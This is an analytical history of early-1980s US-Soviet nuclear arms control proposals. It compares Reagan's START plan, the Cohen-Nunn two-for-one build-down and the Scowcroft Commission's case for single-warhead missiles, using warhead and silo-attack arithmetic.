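Both governments proposed equality, but each chose what to apply it to. The table compares the first phase of the American plan with the Soviet offer of 1982.

| Weapon or measure | Who was ahead | American first phase | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warheads | Soviet Union | at most 2,500 each | no separate limit in the original offer |
| Missiles and bombers combined | Soviet Union | 850 missiles, with bombers near current levels | 1,800 in all |
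| Long-range cruise missiles on bombers | United States | no limit | banned |

The American plan would have removed most of the Soviet lead in ICBM warheads and kept the American lead in cruise missiles. The Soviet plan would have banned the cruise missiles and let the Soviet Union keep most of its ICBM advantage. An equal ceiling removes a gap only in the weapons it covers, so each side could describe its own plan as equal and the other's as one-sided.

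The American choice was partly strategic and partly a matter of advantage. In his May directive, Reagan distinguished ballistic missiles from slow weapons, which he considered suited to retaliation. He also wanted bombers and cruise missiles treated separately so that the United States could keep enough nuclear strength while reducing its missiles. The paper that Clark sent to Reagan in January 1983 described the advantage more openly, summarizing the State Department's position that it was too early to negotiate about cruise missiles because they were "our strong suit."

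Even so, the Soviet complaint differed somewhat from Reagan's lock-in charge against the freeze. The American plan did not stop the Soviet Union from building cruise missiles or better submarines. Soviet officials objected that they would have to destroy a force they had already built and then pay for another, in areas where the United States had a technological lead and they could catch up only slowly and at great expense. Some of the critics in Wrenn's account therefore thought that negotiators should pay more attention to equality of sacrifice, not just equality of result.

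Some of Reagan's former supporters on the right objected that any treaty based on the forces of the time would lock in a Soviet lead and sacrifice important new programs. Cavaiola and Dombey calculated that the proposal would allow almost all of those programs to go forward, which counts against this objection. Verification was a more serious difficulty, because the plan counted warheads instead of silos, and hidden weapons would matter more as the permitted forces became smaller. The administration said it would insist on some form of inspection on Soviet territory but had not yet worked out the details.

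### The changes of 1983

In April 1983 the Scowcroft Commission recommended a small ICBM with a single warhead, but the proposed limit of 850 missiles discouraged such a weapon. A country would need an average of almost six warheads on each missile to use all 5,000 it was permitted, and each single-warhead missile would use up a place. Reagan (1983) announced on 8 June that he would relax the missile limit. He kept the ceiling of 5,000 warheads as the central element of the American position.

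Reagan also denied that the United States was trying to dictate the shape of Soviet forces. He said his negotiators would keep proposing limits on the larger missiles but were ready to limit destructive capacity directly if Moscow preferred. According to a policy paper that Clark sent him in September, the Americans had merged the two phases in their July draft treaty. They had also offered to withdraw the ceilings of 2,500 ICBM warheads, 210 larger ICBMs and 110 heavy ICBMs in exchange for a direct limit on throw-weight, and they no longer insisted that this limit be as low as the American level. This was a real concession on the issue that Soviet officials had attacked most strongly.

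The Soviet negotiators also made concessions. They became willing to drop their proposed ban on air-launched cruise missiles, though not on long-range ones launched from the ground, ships or submarines. They were also willing to modify provisions that would have stopped the deployment of Trident submarines and the Trident II missile. American officials welcomed these changes but said the central Soviet position remained the same.

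The new American limits on bombers and their cruise missiles were much less demanding than those on ICBMs. Reagan's original secret goal for the second phase was 250 bombers on each side. By January 1983 every agency thought the United States could not accept fewer than 350, partly because nothing limited Soviet air defenses, and the July draft allowed 400. Each bomber could carry up to 20 air-launched cruise missiles, so the draft would in theory have allowed 8,000. Clark's paper acknowledged that this was well over twice what the United States planned to build. It listed a limit of 3,000 to 4,000, which would still have matched American plans, as a possible further concession.

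## Retiring two old warheads for each new one: the Cohen–Nunn build-down

Under Reagan's START plan, neither country would retire any weapons until the two had agreed on a set of ceilings, and in early 1983 they were far from agreement. Senator Cohen's build-down instead used a single ratio, under which each side could deploy whatever new weapons it wanted as long as it eliminated two old ones for each.

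### From Cohen's article to the senators' letter

In his *Washington Post* article of 3 January 1983, Cohen proposed that each side start from the SALT II levels and give up "older, less stabilizing" weapons. An editorial note to Lehman's published memorandum quotes the passage. In arms control, a weapon is stabilizing if it can survive an attack and is poorly suited to launching a surprise one. Submarine missiles usually met this definition, unlike large missiles in silos.

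Modernization would therefore cause the reductions. A Trident submarine, for example, had 24 missiles with eight warheads each. To deploy those 192 warheads, the US Navy would have to retire 384 old ones, about as many as two and a half Poseidon submarines carried. It would end up with a newer submarine and 192 fewer warheads. The same two-for-one rule would apply to the MX, which a complete freeze would have stopped. The build-down answered the part of the lock-in charge that mattered most to Reagan, because a country with an aging force could keep replacing it.

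Alton Frye, who directed the Washington office of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for the build-down in public and later in *Foreign Affairs*. At the Federation of American Scientists hearings on 7 March 1983, he presented it as a stopgap. A comprehensive freeze with reductions might take years to negotiate, he argued, and in the meantime both countries could promise to eliminate two warheads for each new one they introduced. Edmund Muskie, a former secretary of state, had endorsed the idea the day before.

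Frye also argued that as their forces shrank, military planners on both sides would care more about whether the weapons they kept could survive an attack, and would spread them out. That is plausible, but reductions could also concentrate weapons. In Tinajero's projection of American forces under START, the navy put its warheads on 12 submarines instead of 32.

The senators also put the idea into a resolution, S. Res. 57, which quickly gained cosponsors even though its sponsors had not defined its terms. In their letter to Senators Kennedy and Hatfield, which the Federation of American Scientists published, von Hippel and Stone wrote that they were astonished at the number of cosponsors, since nobody could yet know what the resolution would do to either side's forces.

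Cohen, Nunn and Percy settled one of those terms in their letter to Reagan of 29 April. In the passage that the Office of the Historian reproduces, they proposed that each country remove two nuclear warheads from its "operational inventory" for each new one it deployed. The agreement would eventually be linked to warhead ceilings from the main negotiations and would depend on agreed procedures and verification. The senators no longer required, in that passage, that the retired weapons be the less stabilizing ones. They told Reagan that their program as a whole would let the United States move ahead with its new weapons while giving Moscow strong reasons to bargain.

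### The cost in warheads

Lehman had written his memorandum for Robert McFarlane, Reagan's deputy national security adviser, in response to the *Post* article. He first complained that Cohen had not defined "weapon" in his plan. It could mean a warhead or bomb, or the missile or bomber that delivered it. SALT II had no overall limit on warheads, so Cohen's reference to its levels suggested missiles and bombers. Lehman concluded that the United States would lose under either reading because it had more left to modernize.

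An attached Defense Department paper, a self-described "rough, but revealing" analysis, gives the warhead calculations. The table shows them and adds retirements for the MX at the same ratio.

| New weapons | New warheads | Old warheads to retire |
|---|---|---|
| American air-launched cruise missiles, by 1984 | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| Six American Trident submarines, by 1985 | 1,152 | 2,304 |
| 100 American MX missiles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
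| Soviet Typhoon submarines, by 1986 | 980 | 1,960 |

The build-down would have had its most striking effect on bombers. Without modernization, American bombers would have carried 2,212 weapons: 1,128 short-range missiles and 1,084 bombs. Deploying the new cruise missiles would have required retiring all but 52 of these. Three groups of aircraft would then have had nothing to carry: 60 B-52Gs that the air force did not plan to convert to cruise missiles, 90 B-52Hs it had not yet converted, and all the FB-111s. There would also have been no bombs for the new B-1, which was supposed to fly through Soviet air defenses and drop them.

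The navy would have had to give up 15 Poseidon submarines by 1985 in exchange for the six Tridents. The ICBM force would have shrunk from about 2,100 Minuteman warheads to about 1,000 MX warheads and perhaps 100 old ones. The Defense Department officials concluded that the United States would lose about 500 bomber warheads and 1,200 submarine warheads from its daily alert force, which they called "near-disarmament."

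The multiplication is correct, but the officials made several choices that enlarged the result. First, they treated all six Tridents as new. The Scowcroft Commission counted 34 American missile submarines with 568 launchers in April 1983. The older submarines had 16 launchers each and the Tridents 24, so three of the 34 must have been Tridents. If the rule had taken effect that spring, it would have applied only to the other three Tridents, whose 576 warheads would have required 1,152 retirements, half the number in the table.

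The number of Poseidon submarines the navy would have had to retire for six Tridents also depends on how warheads are counted. It is 15 if each Poseidon missile counts as ten warheads, or 160 per submarine. It falls to 11 under the SALT II rule, which counted 14 warheads per missile, or 224 per submarine.

The officials didn't explain how they got their figure of 1,200 submarine warheads that would be lost from alert. If 60 percent of submarines were at sea, retiring 2,304 warheads would have taken about 1,380 off patrol, and the Tridents would have put about 690 back. The net loss would have been closer to 700.

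The paper also assumes that each part of the force would offset its new warheads by retiring its own old ones. Cohen's rule did not require this, and his preference for retiring less stabilizing weapons was a reason against it. The United States could have offset most of the Tridents by retiring Minuteman warheads, which it feared losing in their silos. But the three American programs in the table add up to 3,232 new warheads and 6,464 retirements. Only about 2,100 of those retirements could have come from the silos, and the rest would have had to come from submarines and bombers.

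Over a longer period, the rule conflicted with American plans more than Lehman's office suggested. Reagan's full program came to about 8,000 new warheads: 3,200 on cruise missiles, 1,000 on the MX and 3,840 on 20 Tridents. At two for one, deploying them would have required retiring 16,000 old warheads, nearly twice the whole American force by the Congressional Budget Office's count. Even allowing for new weapons already in service, this version of the rule would have let the United States deploy each new type of weapon, but not all of them in the planned numbers.

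The build-down would also have constrained the Soviet Union to some extent. The officials estimated that it had about 1,500 submarine warheads, too few to retire in exchange for six Typhoons, its new class of very large missile submarine. They thought it could build five, but their own figures allowed only four, because retiring all 1,500 warheads would have permitted 750 new ones and each Typhoon carried about 163. As with the Tridents, though, Moscow could have made up the difference by retiring warheads elsewhere in its arsenal.

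### The cost in missiles and bombers

If Cohen had meant missiles and bombers, the 20 Tridents would have counted as 480 new missiles. With 100 MX missiles and 250 modern bombers, the United States would have deployed 830 new delivery vehicles and retired 1,660 old ones. The final total depends on the starting total, which Lehman put between 1,929 and 2,273, depending mainly on whether the B-52s that the air force kept in desert storage counted. His office worked out only the higher case, and the table adds the lower one.

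| | With stored bombers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers at the start | 2,273 | 1,929 |
| Old ones retired | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| Old ones left | 613 | 269 |
| New ones | 830 | 830 |
| Total at the end | 1,443 | 1,099 |
| Soviet lead, if the Soviet force stayed at 2,400 | 957 | 1,301 |

The American force would have ended at 60 percent of the Soviet level in the first case and 46 percent in the second. In his covering note, Lehman estimated that the United States might have 500 to 1,000 fewer missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, so on these assumptions he understated the possible gap.

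The officials assumed, however, that the United States would carry out its entire program and the Soviet Union would build nothing, though in the same paper they expected it to build Typhoons. The Soviet figure of 2,400 also matched the initial limit in SALT II. If Cohen's plan had used the treaty's later limit of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to retire about 150 missiles or bombers before the two-for-one rule applied.

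Many of the American retirements would have happened anyway. Of the 34 American submarines, the 31 that were not Tridents had 496 launchers, which the navy would have to retire by about the end of the decade. The MX would replace 100 Minutemen if the air force put it in existing silos. The two starting totals differ by 344 aircraft, mostly bombers in storage or that the air force was phasing out. Together these make 940, more than half of the 1,660. Officials saw the value of the stored bombers. In their later studies they insisted that any build-down count them, and they expected Moscow to try to leave them out.

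Lehman also objected that this version, because it counted missiles, would allow warheads to increase. That objection does not depend on American plans. The Soviet Union had many old submarine missiles with one warhead each. It could have scrapped two of them for one new Typhoon missile with about eight warheads, adding warheads while its missile total fell. The senators avoided this problem in April by counting warheads instead, which also made Lehman's most dramatic comparison, 1,443 against 2,400, irrelevant to their plan.

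His basic point, that a side with modern weapons could build nothing new while the other had to retire warheads for every improvement, still applied after the change. Officials who studied the build-down later that year agreed that the Soviet Union could increase its lead in warheads by slowing its own programs, but added that it would then give up whatever those programs would have gained. That would have been a considerable sacrifice if the Congressional Budget Office was right that the Soviet total could otherwise double by the mid-1990s.

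### Deciding which weapons are new

A build-down also needs a definition of a new weapon, because a country has to retire warheads only when it deploys one. This was hard to define under Cohen's wording. Lehman's office described the Soviet ICBM force as mostly "a modified force, not a new system." If modifications did not count, the Soviet Union could keep improving its missiles without retiring any warheads.

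In June 1983 the White House ordered work on the build-down to continue as a priority, and officials from several agencies spent the summer on it. Clark sent Reagan a summary in *Build-down Paper*. The officials assumed three kinds of change would require retirements: putting a detectably different type of warhead on an existing missile, deploying a new or modernized missile, and placing any missile, old or new, in a new launcher.

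They acknowledged that this list had gaps. Neither better guidance nor a more powerful explosion from the same warhead would count. Guidance mattered more for the safety of silos because, by the usual formula for attacks on hardened targets, halving a warhead's average miss distance does as much as making its explosion eight times larger. A Soviet program to improve the aim of the SS-18 could therefore have made American silos much more vulnerable without requiring the Soviet Union to retire any old warheads.

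Closing the gap would have required a broader definition of modernization, which would have been hard to draw. Missiles need new parts, and a country may build new copies of an old design. Counting every change as modernization would force a country to shrink its arsenal just to maintain it. But if only entirely new types counted, engineers could avoid the rule by calling almost anything an upgrade.

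Even a clear definition would have helped only if each side could see what the other was doing. American intelligence agencies thought they could monitor fixed launchers best, aircraft and mobile launchers less well, and warheads and bombs worst. They had very low confidence that they could detect warheads being replaced on a missile already in its silo, unless the work visibly altered the launcher. But they were highly confident that they could monitor the destruction of silos and submarines. They could also verify the destruction of missiles and aircraft if each side followed agreed procedures and displayed the wreckage.

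Each side could thus confirm that the other had retired old warheads more easily than it could tell when the rule required it to. The officials saw a significant risk that the Soviet Union would upgrade large parts of its force without admitting that the upgrades required reductions. They noted that the rule would clearly force the United States to reduce but was not guaranteed to force the Soviet Union to do the same. The main American programs were new missiles, submarines and bombers that Congress debated in public, so the United States could not have passed them off as repairs.

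A freeze would have had some of the same problems, since inspectors would still have had to distinguish repairs from improvements. But Forsberg's version would have banned missile tests, which both countries could observe, while a build-down would have let them continue. Christopher Paine made a related argument at the March hearings, that in a partial agreement each loophole the negotiators closed would leave some other way to cheat.

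In *NSC Meeting on Build Down*, Clark listed for Reagan ways that Soviet negotiators might accept the principle while protecting their programs. They could ask for an exemption for improvements to missiles already in service, or propose that the rule cover only types first flight-tested after the agreement took effect. The second option would exempt the SS-X-24, the PL-5 and a successor to the SS-N-18 submarine missile, all in a late stage of development.

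The testing cutoff would also have helped the United States, though less. An agreement reached after the MX's first flight in June 1983 would have exempted that missile, but the Trident II did not fly until 1987. The cutoff date would have determined which country's new missiles required the retirement of old warheads.

Cruise missiles on ships and submarines were an even harder problem. The United States was deploying both nuclear and conventional versions, and the officials thought observers would find it nearly impossible to tell them apart. They also did not want to dismantle weapons assigned to the main nuclear war plan to make room for cruise missiles outside it. They recommended leaving sea-launched cruise missiles out until the United States had worked out a position on them.

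By late September, most of the officials working on the question opposed any rule under which modernization would trigger reductions. In *Clark Group Meeting on Build-Down*, Assistant Secretary of State Howe told Secretary of State George Shultz that they objected to the verification, the definitions and the concept itself. Howe was not enthusiastic either, but he thought the administration could accept such a rule if it added enough qualifications and kept it inside a START treaty.

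### False reductions and the counting rules

Even if the two governments had agreed on what counted as new, they would still have had to agree on how many warheads to count for each retired missile. They could have used SALT II's fixed number for each type, but von Hippel and Stone pointed out that these numbers included many warheads that did not exist, which a country could then claim to have retired.

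For example, if a Poseidon missile carried ten warheads but counted as 14, the United States could retire the missile and deploy seven new warheads. It would be retiring about 1.4 actual warheads for each new one, instead of two. If a Soviet SS-18 carried one warhead but counted as ten, the Soviet Union could replace it with five new warheads, a net increase of four. Von Hippel and Stone calculated that the Soviet Union could trade its 308 heavy missiles for 1,540 new single-warhead missiles, more than its entire existing ICBM force.

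Their last example is less alarming than it sounds. For SS-18s that actually carried ten warheads, the trade would have cut 3,080 warheads to 1,540, all on single-warhead missiles, which is what the Scowcroft Commission wanted. The problem arose only with missiles that carried fewer warheads than the rules assumed, but there were many of these. According to Clark's September paper, the United States had 8,800 ballistic missile warheads under SALT counting rules but had deployed only 7,300.

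Lehman had found the reverse problem on the Soviet side. He wrote that much of the expected increase in Soviet warheads would come from loading ten warheads onto SS-18 missiles that the treaty already counted as carrying ten. Because the treaty would not count those warheads as new, the Soviets would not have to retire any old ones.

The senators' phrase "operational inventory" also left open whether a country had to destroy its retired warheads. William Arkin, an analyst at the Institute for Policy Studies, warned at the March hearings that weapons laboratories could take the working parts out of old warheads and put them into new ones. The officials agreed that it would be hard to monitor whether a warhead had been destroyed, but they thought that destroying its missile would at least give moderate confidence that the warhead had left the normal deployed force.

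### The sponsors' ceiling and Reagan's conditions

The senators' best answer to Lehman was the warhead ceiling, an agreed final level at which reductions would stop. Without one, a country that kept replacing its whole force would go from 8,000 warheads to 4,000 and then to 2,000. The ceiling also gives a way to test the charge of near-disarmament. On Lehman's figures, the Tridents and the MX came to 2,152 new warheads. Retiring two old warheads for each of these would have reduced American missile warheads from about 7,150 to about 5,000, the number Reagan was proposing in START. Without the three Tridents already in service, the total would have stopped near 5,600. The build-down would therefore have cut American missile warheads no further than the administration was proposing.

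Unlike START, the two-for-one rule did not guarantee that the Soviet Union would also come down to that level. If the Soviet Union deployed only the 980 Typhoon warheads, its force would fall from about 7,000 to about 6,000. A final number would fix this if it were a ceiling that both sides had to reach by a certain date, since the Soviet Union would then have to reduce even if it built nothing, but not if it were only a floor at which each side could stop reducing. The senators wrote of ceilings but said only that their plan would "ultimately be linked" to them.

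Reagan replied on 12 May 1983, as votes on the MX approached. In his letter, published by the Reagan Library (1983), he called the build-down a useful means of reduction if the two countries applied it flexibly and negotiated it as part of START. He wanted counting rules for all systems and an agreed floor at which the rule would be suspended, subject to renegotiation. He also wanted the two forces to stay in balance as they shrank, the condition a plain two-for-one rule was least able to meet.

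The officials who studied the options that summer rejected the version closest to the senators' own, which would have applied the two-for-one ratio to missile warheads and bomber weapons together. According to Clark's summary, they rejected it because it undercut the American position in START, which treated bombers separately, and because the final levels some advocates wanted might be too low for military needs. Leaving bomber weapons out would have removed Lehman's case about the 1,080 cruise missiles. But it would also have exempted a category in which the United States led, and the officials expected Moscow to demand that bomber weapons be counted.

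The officials came closer to accepting a two-for-one rule for missile warheads alone. They thought it left some room to negotiate if each Poseidon missile counted as 14 warheads, but too little if it counted as ten, the number they were using in START. At 14, the United States would have been relying partly on warheads that did not exist. The officials rejected this version too, at least until someone found a way to set equal interim limits, which would make both sides reduce whether or not they modernized.

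The sponsors were also moving away from the simple two-for-one rule. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senators seek attrition in old nuclear warheads* (1983) reported that by September, Cohen, Nunn and Percy had a plan that could require retiring as many as three old warheads for each new one and would steadily lower a limit on total destructive capacity.

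## Single-warhead missiles and the Scowcroft Commission

The senators' two-for-one rule would have required a country to retire twenty old warheads for ten new ones, whether it put the new ones on one large missile or on ten small ones. The Scowcroft Commission thought this choice mattered more than how fast the totals fell. It saw land-based missiles with many warheads as the main source of danger because they were such attractive targets, and it wanted treaties that would lead both countries to replace them with single-warhead missiles.

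### The arithmetic of attacking a silo

An attacker could not count on destroying a silo with one warhead, which might fail or land too far away, so analysts usually assumed the attacker would use two. Tinajero considered two accurate warheads enough to destroy a silo with high confidence. Cavaiola and Dombey were more cautious, estimating that two half-megaton warheads had a 77 percent chance of destroying an existing silo in 1983, and that better accuracy would raise this to 88 percent in 1990 and 94 percent in 1996.

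An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo eliminates ten warheads if the missile carries ten, but only one if it is a single-warhead missile. If a missile carries k warheads and two attacking warheads have a probability p of destroying it, each attacking warhead destroys kp/2 warheads on average. When p is 88 percent, that average is 4.4 for a ten-warhead missile and 0.44 for a single-warhead one.

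Large missiles also make the attack easier to carry out. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), which disputes that American silos were in such danger, quotes a common assumption of the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. The number makes sense if the 210 were SS-18s, which would have carried ten warheads each, or two for every American silo. An attacker with single-warhead missiles would have needed 2,100 of them to do the same.

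In a crisis, this arithmetic would add to the pressure to launch vulnerable missiles early, and the opponent might attack first to prevent that. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces described a stable balance as one in which neither country expected to gain much by striking first or felt forced to launch its weapons to save them.

### Why cuts alone could make silos more vulnerable

The table applies the two-warhead rule to the forces of 1983, to Tinajero's projection of the START ceilings with 100 MX missiles, and to a hypothetical agreement that leaves each side 500 single-warhead missiles. It assumes that every attack succeeds, so it shows the worst case for the defender.

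| Attack on all the other side's ICBMs | Attacker's ICBM warheads per target | Warheads needed | Warheads destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet attack, 1983 | 4.8 | 2,094 of about 5,000 | 2,150 |
| American attack, 1983 | 1.5 | 2,796, but only 2,150 available | full attack impossible |
| Soviet attack under START | 5.3 | 940 of 2,500 | 2,110 |
| American attack under START | 5.7 | 740 of 2,110 | 2,500 |
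| Attack by either side, 500 single-warhead missiles each | 1.0 | 1,000, but only 500 available | full attack impossible |

START would have halved the number of Soviet ICBM warheads, but in the projection the number of American ICBMs would have fallen by a slightly larger proportion, from 1,047 to 470, so each American missile would have faced more Soviet warheads than before. A Soviet attack would also have destroyed more warheads for each one it used. In 1983 the Soviet Union would have used roughly one warhead for each one it destroyed, because American ICBMs carried only about two on average. Under START it would have used fewer than half as many to destroy almost the same number.

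The change is even larger for Soviet silos. In 1983 the United States had too few ICBM warheads to aim two at each of them, and the commission thought even the best American missiles, the 550 Minuteman IIIs, could threaten only a small share of hardened Soviet targets. In the START projection, a full attack on the Soviet silos would take 740 warheads, and the United States would have 1,000 accurate ones on the MX alone. Each country could then have threatened the other's whole silo force, which the commission thought only the Soviet Union could do in 1983.

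Lower totals don't solve the problem. Suppose each side has W warheads on its ICBMs, with k on each missile. Each side then has W/k missiles, so the number of attacking warheads per target is W ÷ (W/k) = k. Because this ratio doesn't depend on W, halving both forces would not have changed it.

With one warhead on each missile, the ratio is one. A country with 500 such missiles, using two against each silo, could attack 250 of its opponent's 500. It would then have none left, and its opponent would have 250. Tinajero warned that if accuracy improved until one warhead was enough for each silo, the START forces might give both countries a military reason to strike first. If both sides had only single-warhead missiles, an attacker with that accuracy would still use up one missile for each one it destroyed.

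Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, made a similar calculation a few weeks before the commission reported. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, he estimated that Reagan's proposal would raise the ratio of Soviet warheads to American ICBMs from under five to over six. His figure is higher than the one in the table because he assumed that each side would keep at most 400 ICBMs. He also warned that better methods of hunting submarines could endanger the smaller American submarine fleet as well as the ICBMs.

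Countries could also keep more silos than missiles. Tinajero considered a version of START in which each side hid its missiles among its existing silos. The Soviet Union would have had to use 2,000 of its 2,500 warheads to attack 1,000 American silos, and many of those warheads would have struck empty silos. The United States would not have had enough warheads to cover all the Soviet silos. But inspectors would have had to count the missiles without learning which silos held them, and Tinajero thought a procedure for this would be hard to devise.

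### Limits that count warheads

The commission blamed earlier arms control for part of the problem. If a treaty limits the number of missiles, each country gets the most from its allowance by building large ones and filling them with warheads. Cost was another reason to build large missiles, since every missile needs its own expensive guidance system however many warheads it carries.

The limit of 850 missiles in START discouraged small missiles in the same way. The New York Times' *U.S. Studies Shift in Stand at Strategic Arms Talks* (1983) reported that by the end of April officials were considering whether to raise or drop the limit. Reagan relaxed it in June 1983.

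The commission recommended limiting both sides to equal numbers of warheads of roughly equal yield, or explosive power. A ten-warhead missile would then count as ten warheads toward the limit, and a small single-warhead missile as one. Without the yield condition, a country could fill its quota with enormous warheads. Cavaiola and Dombey noted that the Soviet Union had put single warheads of about 25 megatons on some of its SS-18s, fifty times the yield they assumed for an ordinary warhead. Writing in Time, Kissinger proposed limiting throw-weight for the same reason.

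A limit on warheads would remove the penalty on small missiles but wouldn't require anyone to build them, and large ones would still be cheaper. The commission expected each government to spread out its permitted warheads for its own safety. It wanted arms control to "channel" modernization in this direction and considered simple totals more likely to last than detailed rules about each kind of weapon.

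The commission therefore put less weight on speed than either Reagan or the supporters of a freeze did. It wrote that encouraging less vulnerable forces was "more important than reducing quickly the absolute number of warheads deployed." It warned against cuts so fast that they left an enemy only a few missiles or submarines to attack.

The build-down fitted this approach reasonably well. The commission noted that some proposals in Congress would force reductions in warheads "as a price of modernization," while others would encourage small missiles directly, and it called both general directions consistent with its own. It did not endorse a particular ratio, ceiling or schedule. To favor small missiles, a build-down would have had to require retiring more old warheads for each new warhead on a large missile than for each one on a small missile, which the two-for-one rule did not do.

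### The small missile, the MX and arms control

The commission presented its proposals for the small missile, the MX and warhead limits as a single program, and insisted that no part would work alone.

The small missile would weigh about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. The commission wanted design work to begin at once, full-scale development to start in 1987 and the first missiles to be ready in the early 1990s. It left open whether the missile would be based in a hardened silo or carried around a military base on a vehicle that could withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The missile became known as Midgetman, and the United States never deployed it.

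An attacker who does not know where a mobile missile is has to bombard the whole area where it might be. In an appendix, Cavaiola and Dombey calculated what the United States would need for 600 missiles to survive an attack by 4,000 Soviet warheads, about two-thirds of the Soviet ICBM force. One option was 1,000 vehicles, each able to withstand a blast pressure of 20 pounds per square inch, spread over 50,000 square nautical miles, an area about the size of Oklahoma. The attacker would use ten warheads for each of the 400 vehicles it destroyed. If a treaty halved the attacking force, two-thirds of the area would be enough.

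The commission gave several reasons for putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos in the meantime:

- The Soviet Union would have little reason to negotiate over its ICBMs if the United States canceled the only new one it could deploy in the 1980s. The commission cited the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which it said Moscow had signed only because the United States was building a defense of its own.
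- Canceling the missile after spending more than $5 billion on it, and after four presidents had called it important, would suggest a lack of will.
- Moscow could quickly destroy hardened American targets, and Washington needed some ability to do the same.
- The existing American ICBMs were aging.

The administration had planned to put the MX in 100 new, closely spaced silos. The commission estimated that its program would cost $19.9 billion over five years instead of $22.9 billion. But that total included only $5.3 billion for developing the small missile and studying how to base it. Most of the cost of deploying it would come later.

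### Kissinger's ten-year plan

Kissinger, a senior counselor to the commission, wanted to move faster. In his Time essay, he proposed that both countries eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads within about ten years and agree on a low number of single-warhead missiles, perhaps 500 each. The Soviet Union would destroy its SS-18s over three years starting in 1986, and both countries would begin dismantling their other MIRVed ICBMs in 1990. Submarine missiles would also move to single warheads, over about 15 years.

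He was more willing than the commission to trade away the MX. The United States would postpone it if Moscow agreed to destroy the SS-18s, and abandon it once they were gone. If Moscow refused, the United States would make the change alone and would size its new force by the number of Soviet warheads and how many American missiles would survive an attack. The Soviet Union could then limit the American force by cutting its own warheads.

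Kissinger had helped create the problem he was now trying to solve. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kissinger's second thoughts* pointed out that during the first SALT talks he had rejected his aides' proposal to ban MIRVs, which the Soviet Union did not yet have. The article still said his new idea deserved consideration.

### Ten-warhead missiles in vulnerable silos

The MX was the plan's most obvious weakness. By the commission's own reasoning, a ten-warhead missile in a silo was the worst target to offer, because 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 1,000 American ones. Cavaiola and Dombey estimated that only about 10 percent of the MX missiles would survive a major Soviet attack in 1990, and 5 percent in 1996.

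The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) collected statements from the many officials who had earlier opposed putting the missile in these silos. William Perry, a former Pentagon official who later served on the commission, warned in 1981 that doing so "simply increases the hair trigger" on both sides.

The commission argued that the Soviet Union could not destroy both the American ICBMs and the bombers in a surprise attack. Soviet submarine missiles could reach the bomber bases quickly, but only Soviet ICBMs were accurate enough to destroy silos, and they took longer to arrive. If Moscow launched both at once, explosions at the bomber bases would give Washington more than a quarter of an hour to launch its ICBMs. If Moscow delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, the bombers on alert would have time to take off.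 The commission concluded that vulnerable silos were tolerable for the time being, as long as the United States was working on a missile that could survive an attack on its own.

Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, told a Senate subcommittee on 22 April that this defense would soon stop holding. It depended on Soviet submarine missiles being too inaccurate to hit silos, and Scowcroft had told senators that it would hold only until that changed. The MX would not be fully deployed until the late 1980s. The United States planned to put the accurate Trident II on its submarines in 1989, and Stone expected the Soviet Union to deploy a similarly accurate missile within a few years. He also asked why the country should spend tens of billions of dollars on a small mobile missile if land-based missiles no longer had to survive by themselves.

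The commission answered the second question by distinguishing the near term from the long term. This distinction is a weaker answer to the first question, because the MX would still be in its silos in the long term. The timing argument also relied on a president deciding within minutes to launch the ICBMs, which was the kind of pressure the single-warhead missile was supposed to remove.

The commission said 100 MX missiles would not threaten stability because they could not attack every Soviet silo. At two warheads per silo, their 1,000 warheads could indeed cover only 500 of nearly 1,400 silos. But Soviet planners might reasonably have worried that 616 of those warheads would be enough to attack all 308 SS-18s, which could carry more than half of the Soviet ICBM warheads.

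Politics helps explain the combination. According to *The Politics of Saving the MX*, Reagan could get the missile only if at least 30 House members changed their votes, and many members wanted serious arms control in return.

### The cost and difficulty of hiding small missiles

Spreading warheads over more missiles costs more. Cavaiola and Dombey reported a Defense Department estimate that 1,000 small missiles on trucks would cost $46.2 billion to buy and about $107 billion to buy and operate for 20 years. They calculated that up to nine more Trident submarines could replace the surviving warheads of both the small missile and the MX at less than a third of the combined cost. But the country would have relied more on submarines, and the commission wanted ICBMs partly as insurance in case the Soviet Union learned to find the submarines. The commission also recommended research on smaller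 submarines with fewer missiles, so that each would be a less valuable target.

Land was another difficulty. The military and the Department of Energy owned 17,000 square nautical miles in the southwestern United States, about a third of the Oklahoma-sized area in the earlier example. On that land, the United States would have needed more than 3,000 vehicles of the same strength, or 900 that could withstand three times the pressure. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary and another of the commission's counselors, warned in a statement reprinted by the federation that the cost and the amount of land could be prohibitive without severe limits on Soviet warheads.

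The small missile therefore depended on Soviet restraint more than the commission's plan suggested. If the United States replaced its large missiles and the Soviet Union kept 5,000 ICBM warheads, Moscow could still aim two at each of 1,000 small missiles in silos. It would use 2,000 warheads to destroy at most 1,000, but would have 3,000 left. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that nearly half of 500 small missiles would survive an attack if the Soviet Union stayed within limits like those of SALT, and warned that a Soviet buildup could threaten their survival.

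The missile also had to weigh no more than 15 tons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* (1983) reported doubts among congressional experts that such a small missile could carry both a precise guidance system and a large enough warhead over the required distance. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983), by contrast, saw no reason the missile could not be ready before 1990 and criticized the commission for not recommending a crash program.

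Mobile missiles were harder to attack partly because they were harder to find, which also made it harder to verify compliance with a treaty. The federation summarized a Congressional Research Service study by Louis Finch of two ways to operate them. If the trucks carrying the missiles could go anywhere, satellites probably could not count them, and inspectors would have to visit factories and be confident that there were no secret factories. If the trucks had to stay on military bases, each country would still need to know that the other had none elsewhere.

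Kissinger proposed permitting enough missiles that a few hidden ones would make little difference. Any violation large enough to upset the balance would then be large enough to detect. This conflicts somewhat with the aim of very low numbers, and he acknowledged that better inspection would allow lower limits. Single-warhead missiles would at least make warheads easier to count. If each side could keep only missiles it had never tested with more than one warhead, inspectors would not need to guess how many each one carried.

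### Moscow's reasons to refuse

Air & Space Forces Magazine complained that the commission never explained why Moscow would accept new rules that took away its advantage in ICBMs.

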